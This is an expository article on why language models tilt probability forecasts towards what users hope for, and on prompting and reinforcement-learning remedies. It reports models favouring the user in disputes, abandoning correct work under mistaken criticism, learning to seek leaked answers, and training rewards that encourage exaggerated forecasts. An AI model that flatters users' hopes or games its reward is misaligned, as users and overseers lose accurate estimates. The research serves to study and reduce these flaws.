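Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They say this drop offset only about a third of the model's Skew of +10, and conclude that a user's warning can't erase the bias.

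Skew can't support that conclusion, because it would stay the same even if the model followed the warning perfectly.

It is also unclear which answers the mean of 49.5 covers. GPT-5.4's answers about success and failure together average about 55, so it can't be the mean of both. It is very close to the model's balanced chance of success, 49.4%, which is calculated by converting the answers about failure into chances of success. If the mean is that balanced figure, the warning made the model's estimates about 3.5 points less optimistic, as requested. There is no way to tell whether this made them more accurate, because the scenarios have no right answers.

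A warning about optimism would do little to reduce the effect of a user's wishes. If it lowered every estimate of success by 3.5 points, the founder's adviser would go from 53% to 49.5% and the rival's adviser from 37% to 33.5%. The desirability effect would still be 8 points, and the rival's forecast, which was already too low, would become less accurate.

Warning a model against favouring the user can make it favour the other person instead. In the disputes, Christian and Mazor told the models not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour. GPT-4.1 went from favouring the user by 9.3 to favouring the other person by 5.9, while Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11. A forecaster who finds a wording that works on one model therefore has to test it again before using it on another.

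A correction can also be right on average but wrong for particular questions. Even without a warning, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, and subtracting its average lean from every answer would make those cases worse. Asking each question again with the stakes reversed and averaging the two answers avoids this, because it cancels the shift on that question in whichever direction it runs.

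### Asking for the other side's case

Self-criticism prompts have had some success against the overconfidence of debaters. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen tested two of them on models debating identical copies of themselves. One told debaters to think through why they would win but also to consider explicitly why their opponent could win. The other had them reason about the debate from a changed perspective:

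| Prompt | Bet after opening | Bet after closing | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Consider why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Change of perspective | 71.0 | 76.7 | 5.7 |

Both prompts reduced the rise in confidence, but debaters still finished overconfident. Bets between identical opponents should average 50. Debaters who considered their opponent's case finished about 20 points above that, compared with 25 in the standard debates. The change of perspective halved the rise, but those debaters started higher and finished slightly above debaters in the standard debates.

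The results also varied between models. When the models considered the opponent's case, the average closing bet fell from 88 to 73 for QwQ 32B and from 86 to 73 for Gemma 3 27B, but rose from 62 to 70 for DeepSeek's chat model. Each average covers only twelve bets, so these figures are rough.

These debates, like the original ones, can't separate a wish to win from other causes of overconfidence. The prompt may simply have reminded debaters of arguments they had neglected.

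A forecaster who uses the idea should ask for reasons both for and against an outcome. Asking only why the product might miss its target would probably lower the founder's forecast, but it would lower the rival's too.

### Recording a judgment before the user reacts

Bui addresses a later stage, when a user challenges an answer the model has already given. Before reading the user's reply, the model writes a private list of its main claims, the evidence for each, and its confidence in each from 0 to 1. Bui calls these entries bets because the model commits to them in advance.

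The model's next step depends on the list and on how specific the complaint is. If its confidence in a claim is at least 0.5, it responds to a vague complaint by keeping the work and asking what went wrong, and to a specific one by checking the reported fault and revising only if it finds an error. If its confidence is lower, it asks a question when the complaint is vague and fixes the claim when the complaint is specific.

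Bui, who works at Google, tested this on five Gemini models, mainly measuring how often mistaken criticism led a model to spoil correct work. In one set of code-review tasks, this happened in 9–28% of cases without the list and in at most 0.2% with it. On a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell from 9–17% to 4–8%. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, got worse on a test with professional reports, where its rate rose from 0% to 6.7%, but the test had only 20 scenarios and the rise was probably due to a single case.

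The timing of the list mattered most. Writing it after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit of writing it beforehand. Telling the models to be more stubborn made them give way less often, but only because they also rejected valid corrections.

The users in these experiments complained about work that could be checked with a test or a known answer. They did not hope for a particular outcome, and a forecast can't be checked when it is made. Still, the timing result suggests asking for a forecast before mentioning a stake in the outcome. The lawsuit experiments support this order, since participants who learned their side only after reading the file made less partisan predictions.

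### Asking for several estimates

Another common idea is to average several estimates. This can reduce noise, but it can't remove a desirability effect that shifts every estimate in the same direction. If the founder's adviser gives five estimates that are each 8 points too high, their average is also 8 points too high.

Averaging reduces noise more when the estimates come from separate conversations. Averaging five answers from separate conversations cuts a standard deviation of 10 points to about 4.5. Five estimates in one reply influence one another, and if their correlation is 0.8, averaging cuts the standard deviation only to about 9.2.

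*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for a single estimate with asking for five weighted estimates in one reply. It tested six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for familiar biases such as hindsight bias, base-rate neglect and anchoring on an irrelevant number, but not for desirability effects.

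Jhang registered 45 directional hypotheses in advance, and the data confirmed 11. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as worth caring about, and it was harmful. When the open model gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had already happened, requiring it to produce five estimates moved its probability further from 100%.

In a later experiment, asking a model to weight its five estimates raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points. Using those weights instead of a plain average changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the request itself apparently made the estimates worse. On problems with a calculable answer, having the model work through the arithmetic brought its error close to the lowest possible.

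### When the stake is evidence

Removing a stake can also remove information. In the earlier example, the founder's high hopes were evidence that raised the chance of success from 60% to 75%, so a forecast made without them would be 15 percentage points too low.

A founder can often keep the evidence in her prompt and hide only that it concerns her. "The founder has high hopes and has invested her savings" gives the model the same facts as "I have high hopes and have invested my savings". In the disputes, Christian and Mazor's blinded prompts likewise kept both accounts and changed only the labels. This may fail if the file obviously comes from inside the founder's company, since the model could guess who is asking.

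If the founder also wants to know how much to invest, the model needs information about her circumstances. She can first get the probability from a blinded conversation, then give that number to the model in another conversation and ask for advice.

### A procedure for forecasters

1. Start a new conversation and describe the event and the evidence without saying who is asking or what they want. Report any informative hope or investment as a fact about a third person. A model can't react to a stake that it doesn't know about, and Christian and Mazor found that instructions to ignore biasing details are a poor substitute. Deleting the details partway through a conversation isn't enough, since GPT-4.1's answers then ended up almost twice as far from the blinded ones as with no instruction.

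2. Ask for the best reasons on each side before asking for a number. The support for this comes from debates, where a similar prompt helped on average but not with every model.

3. Ask for the probability that the event will happen and, in a separate conversation, the probability that it won't. Subtract the second answer from 100 and average the two. This cancels acquiescence if the additive model holds, but there seems to be no published test of whether the average predicts real events better when users have a stake.

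4. If the stake has to stay in the prompt, repeat both questions with the stake reversed and average all four answers. The disputes show that swapping the user's side can expose a large bias. That averaging removes the bias from a forecast is so far only arithmetic. If the two versions are far apart, the forecaster should distrust the average as well, because the opposite wishes may not be equally strong.

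5. Save the forecast and the main reasons for it before discussing it with the model, and change it later only in response to a specific new fact. Bui's results support recording a judgment before the user reacts, though only for work whose correctness someone can check.

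## Does training on resolved questions remove the effect?

Training on resolved questions makes models' forecasts more accurate and better calibrated, but no published study seems to have measured a desirability effect before and after such training. The training may not remove the effect, because the questions don't come from a user who hopes for a particular outcome. It therefore wouldn't penalize a model that leans towards an outcome only when its user hopes for it.

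### How the training works

The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, applied it to a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in these steps:

1. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket whose outcomes were already known. The model must not know them, so such studies try to use events from after its original training data ended.
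2. For each question, they picked a random date on which betting was open and put news headlines from before that date in the prompt.
3. The model wrote out its reasoning and a probability several times.
4. Each forecast earned a reward equal to minus its Brier score.
5. An update made forecasts with above-average rewards more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them.

Suppose an event has a 40% chance and the model samples four forecasts. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the average of the four:

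| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.175 | +0.125 | +0.005 |
| 40% | −0.045 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| 50% | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.005 |
| 60% | +0.155 | −0.145 | −0.025 |

A single update can reinforce a poor forecast, since the 60% forecast gets the biggest boost whenever the event happens. Over many events, the honest forecast gains most because a forecast loses, on average, the square of its distance from the true chance.

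### What a lean costs

A forecast that is too high by *v* adds *v*² to the expected Brier score. If the founder's adviser says 48% when the file supports 40%, the expected score rises by 0.08² = 0.0064.

The average penalty for a lean is small compared with the luck in each outcome. If an event's true chance is 40%, a forecast of 48% gets a Brier score 0.090 better than a forecast of 40% when the event happens and 0.070 worse when it doesn't. The average penalty is 0.0064, but the difference in scores has a standard deviation of about 0.078, so the average reaches two standard errors only after about 600 independent questions. For a true chance *p* and a lean *v* (0.08 here), the number of questions needed is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*v*², which gives 9,600 for a lean of 2 points. Even with that many questions, a researcher would miss the lean about half the time, because luck is as likely to push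 the result below two standard errors as above.

Averaging the forecast errors reveals a bias with fewer questions than comparing scores does. If forecasts average 48% and 40% of the events happen, about 150 questions are enough to detect the 8-point gap. A 2-point gap takes about 2,400. Studies of this kind train on thousands of questions, so they have enough data to correct even a small bias, provided that the model shows it on the training prompts.

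### Stakes that are missing from training

A general lean towards good news would show up in a model's forecasts on the resolved questions used in training. If the model overestimated the probability of every drug approval and underestimated the probability of every bank failure, it would lose points on both, and training would push against the bias.

Training on resolved questions may not remove a lean that depends on the user. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the same instructions for every question. They addressed the model as a forecasting analyst and asked for a well-calibrated forecast, without mentioning anyone who wants a particular outcome. A model could learn to answer 40% to this prompt while still telling the founder 48% and her rival 32%, and it would get the same training rewards as an unbiased model.

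The correction might carry over to questions where the user hopes for a particular outcome. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found that forecasting practice also improved calibration on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. The habits that Howe and Carroll trained into models persisted when later prompts called for the opposite behaviour, so a habit of honest forecasting might also persist when the user is hopeful. But the factual tests also had no stakes, and Howe and Carroll trained habits about which option to recommend rather than forecasts.

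### What the studies found

The studies in this table all trained existing models on resolved questions. Besides the two by Turtel and colleagues already mentioned, it includes Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, who had a model make two different forecasts for each question and trained it to prefer the one closer to the outcome. It also includes Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, who generated questions automatically from news articles and rewarded the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and the frequency of events, calculated within groups of similar forecasts:

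| Study | Model | Training questions | Brier score, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, preferred forecasts | Phi-4 14B | 9,427 | 0.221, 0.200 | Not reported |
| The same study | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9,427 | 0.212, 0.197 | Not reported |
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket questions | DeepSeek-R1 14B | About 110,000, mostly synthetic | 0.215, 0.190 | 0.089, 0.062 |
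| Turtel and colleagues, news questions | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 |
| Turtel and colleagues, scoring rules | GPT-OSS-120B | 7,076 | 0.186, 0.165 | 0.110, 0.057 |

The rows can't be ranked against one another because each study used different test questions. The third row also combines seven forecasts per question after training, which accounts for some of its gain. The fourth uses 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, on which the untrained model scored barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

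The study of preferred forecasts has the best control, which used further copies of both models trained on the same forecasts but with the preferred one chosen at random. Those copies scored 0.214 and 0.212, so most of the improvement came from the outcomes rather than from extra practice with news summaries.

None of these studies reports a test that pairs the same question with opposite wishes about the outcome. A change in the overall score can't substitute for that test. In the scoring-rule study, training improved the Brier score by 0.021. Removing an 8-point lean from every forecast would account for almost a third of that gain, but many other improvements to the forecasts could do the same.

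### Less bias, but which bias?

Turtel and colleagues estimated how much of that improvement came from reduced bias, using a statistical model that divides forecasting errors into bias, noise and missing information. They trained a separate copy of the language model with each of five scoring rules that reward honest forecasts. Reduced bias contributed most in every copy, though only narrowly in one. In the copy trained on the Brier score, reduced bias lowered the expected score by 5.8%, better use of information by 3.7% and less noise by 0.4%.

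That analysis measures bias as the average amount by which forecasts of "yes" are too high or too low. If a model overrates good outcomes by 8 points and "yes" is good news on half of the questions, its forecasts are 8 points too high on those questions and 8 points too low on the rest, so its average bias is zero. The reported reduction could therefore come entirely from less acquiescence, or from learning that only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes". After training, the models did give far more low forecasts.

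A model that habitually gives low probabilities can score well on questions about events that mostly don't happen. If 20% of events happen, always answering 20% earns a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25, although neither answer distinguishes one event from another. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) concluded that this habit probably explained their results with PaLM 2, a Google model. They proposed averaging the scores separately for events that happened and events that didn't, then giving the two averages equal weight. Always answering 20% then scores (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. This weighted score helps detect the habit, but it is unsuitable as a reward because it penalises honest forecasts of rare events.

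Complementary pairs can also reveal whether a model lowers every answer, since its forecasts for an event and its negation will then total less than 100%. Chandak and colleagues checked such pairs on Qwen3-8B before and after training, using the betting score that Paleka and colleagues devised for inconsistent forecasts. The average score rose from 0.043 to 0.063, so the model became less coherent on these pairs. Forecasting 60% for both outcomes would give about the old average, and forecasting 62% for both would give about the new one. The model improved on most of the other consistency checks.

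The scores don't show whether the totals were above or below 100%. It is also unclear how much consistency improved overall, because the paper's main text gives a 44% improvement on the betting measure, while its detailed results give 15%. Training on outcomes did not fix the error most easily mistaken for optimism or pessimism.

### Leaked answers

Training on past events works only if the answers stay out of the prompt. Chandak and colleagues had a model write questions from news articles and found that over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. The model they trained on the unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer instead of estimating. They removed the leaks and replaced live web search with monthly news archives, since a publisher may update an old article after the event.

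Other leaks are less obvious. A question such as "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve before December only if the minister resigns. A researcher who collects resolved questions of this kind in June will therefore find only those where a minister resigned. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they collected the data. They also trained on each question only once, because a model trained repeatedly on a question can memorize its answer.

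Leaked results could hide a desirability effect as well as inflate accuracy. A model with access to the result can repeat it instead of estimating a probability, so it may give the founder and her rival the same answer.

Filtering can also leave a model with outdated evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches for evidence itself, with three filters to block anything published after the forecast date. In one example, the model was asked in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filters rejected the pages it tried to open, and the remaining evidence was so old that its reasoning discussed what Trump would do if he won the 2024 election. It answered 20%, no meeting took place, and it received an excellent Brier score of 0.04. The reward depends only on the forecast probability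 and the outcome, so a sound argument, a lucky one and one biased by desirability all receive the same reward if they lead to the same probability.

Training a model to forecast events that are still open prevents leaks, since nobody knows the answers yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model this way for eight days and found that its forecasts improved on a fixed set of 500 questions. However, training has to wait for the outcomes, which makes long-range questions impractical.

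### Rewards that favour extreme forecasts

A small change to the reward can make training favor exaggerated forecasts. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the model samples forecasts of 60% and 90%. Under the plain Brier reward, the 90% forecast scores 0.075 above the pair's average if the event happens and 0.225 below it if it doesn't. Its expected score relative to that average is 0.6 × 0.075 − 0.4 × 0.225 = −0.045, so training discourages it.

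GRPO, a popular training algorithm, then divides each difference by the spread of the rewards for that question. With two forecasts, this turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1. The 90% forecast then averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so training encourages the exaggeration. Consistent with this, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale under the standard algorithm, compared with 7.9% without the division. In one case, the model trained with the standard algorithm described an outcome's probability as "almost zero" and then gave a forecast of exactly zero.

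Training a model to prefer whichever forecast was closer to the outcome has the same flaw, because it ignores how much closer that forecast was. This may explain why, in the study that used this method, DeepSeek-R1 missed by more than 71 percentage points slightly more often after training, even though the share of its forecasts within about 22 points of the outcome rose from 23% to 33%.

Rewarding only correct answers is worse still, because the model gets the same reward for a wrong answer however confident it is. Chandak and colleagues trained a model this way on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and its confidence became so unreliable that it would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence. When they rewarded only the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the two rewards together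 reduced this to about 4%.

Extreme forecasts would also complicate a test of desirability, because an effect that multiplies the odds barely changes a probability near 0% or 100%. A model that became overconfident in training could therefore seem less biased unless researchers measured the shift in log-odds.

### How models compare with human forecasters

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with the forecasting group Mantic, reports that leading AI entrants rival the top people in the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting tournament. In the Fall 2025 round, Mantic's system beat the community prediction, which combines the forecasts of Metaculus users. Mantic is describing its own success, but the tournament collects forecasts before the outcomes are known, so leaked answers are not a concern.

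Prediction markets remain harder to beat. In Turtel and colleagues' study of Polymarket questions, the market price scored 0.151 and the trained model 0.190, where lower is better. The model's forecasts did contain some information that the price lacked, since simulated bets based on them made money on questions where the market was between 40% and 60%.

In the newest comparison, by Afifi and colleagues, the trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better). They present their model as beating every frontier model they tested, but if two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the standard error on the gap between their scores is about 0.006, so a gap of 0.002 means little. Both models also scored worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% to every question, while market traders scored 0.189.

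The researchers made this test hard by hiding the market price and using only questions that traders had considered uncertain. When models could see the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. The comparison doesn't include the models released in September 2026.

Accuracy like this is weak evidence about desirability effects. An entrant that shifted its forecasts 5 percentage points towards the outcomes its users wanted would worsen its Brier score by only 0.0025, and in a tournament there may be no user who wants a particular outcome.

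### A test with random stakes

To find out whether training removes the effect, researchers could add randomly assigned stakes to resolved questions and keep the Brier score as the training reward. In the office sweepstake described earlier, for example, the user would have drawn "yes" in one prompt and "no" in another. The honest forecast is the same in both, so a model that shifted its forecast by *v* towards the user's draw would worsen its Brier score by *v*² on average.

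The experiment needs four copies of one model:

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Resolved questions without stakes |
| 3 | The same questions with random stakes |
| 4 | The same questions and stakes, with outcomes shuffled between questions |

Researchers would then measure *v* for all four copies on new questions, with the user wanting "yes", wanting "no" or having no stake. If *v* is much smaller for the second copy than for the first, ordinary outcome training is enough. If it is smaller only for the third, the training prompts have to include the stakes. The fourth copy shows how much of any change comes from merely seeing more prompts of this kind.

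Some stakes should appear only in the final test. The third copy might train on sweepstakes and prizes, then be tested on prompts that assign it a side or come from users who say they are hopeful. Otherwise, the test could miss that the copy had only learned to ignore the word "sweepstake" and was still biased with other stakes.

Measuring *v* this way takes far fewer questions than detecting the lean in a Brier score, because luck in the outcomes doesn't affect the gap between two forecasts of the same event. If single answers vary by 10 points, 500 questions with one answer per version give a standard error of about 0.3 points on *v*. Outcomes are still needed to check accuracy, since a model that answers 27% to everything also has a *v* of zero.

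The researchers should also check that the third copy still uses hopes when they are informative, as the founder's can be. A model trained on thousands of sweepstake draws, where hopes are uninformative, might learn to disregard the founder's hopes too.
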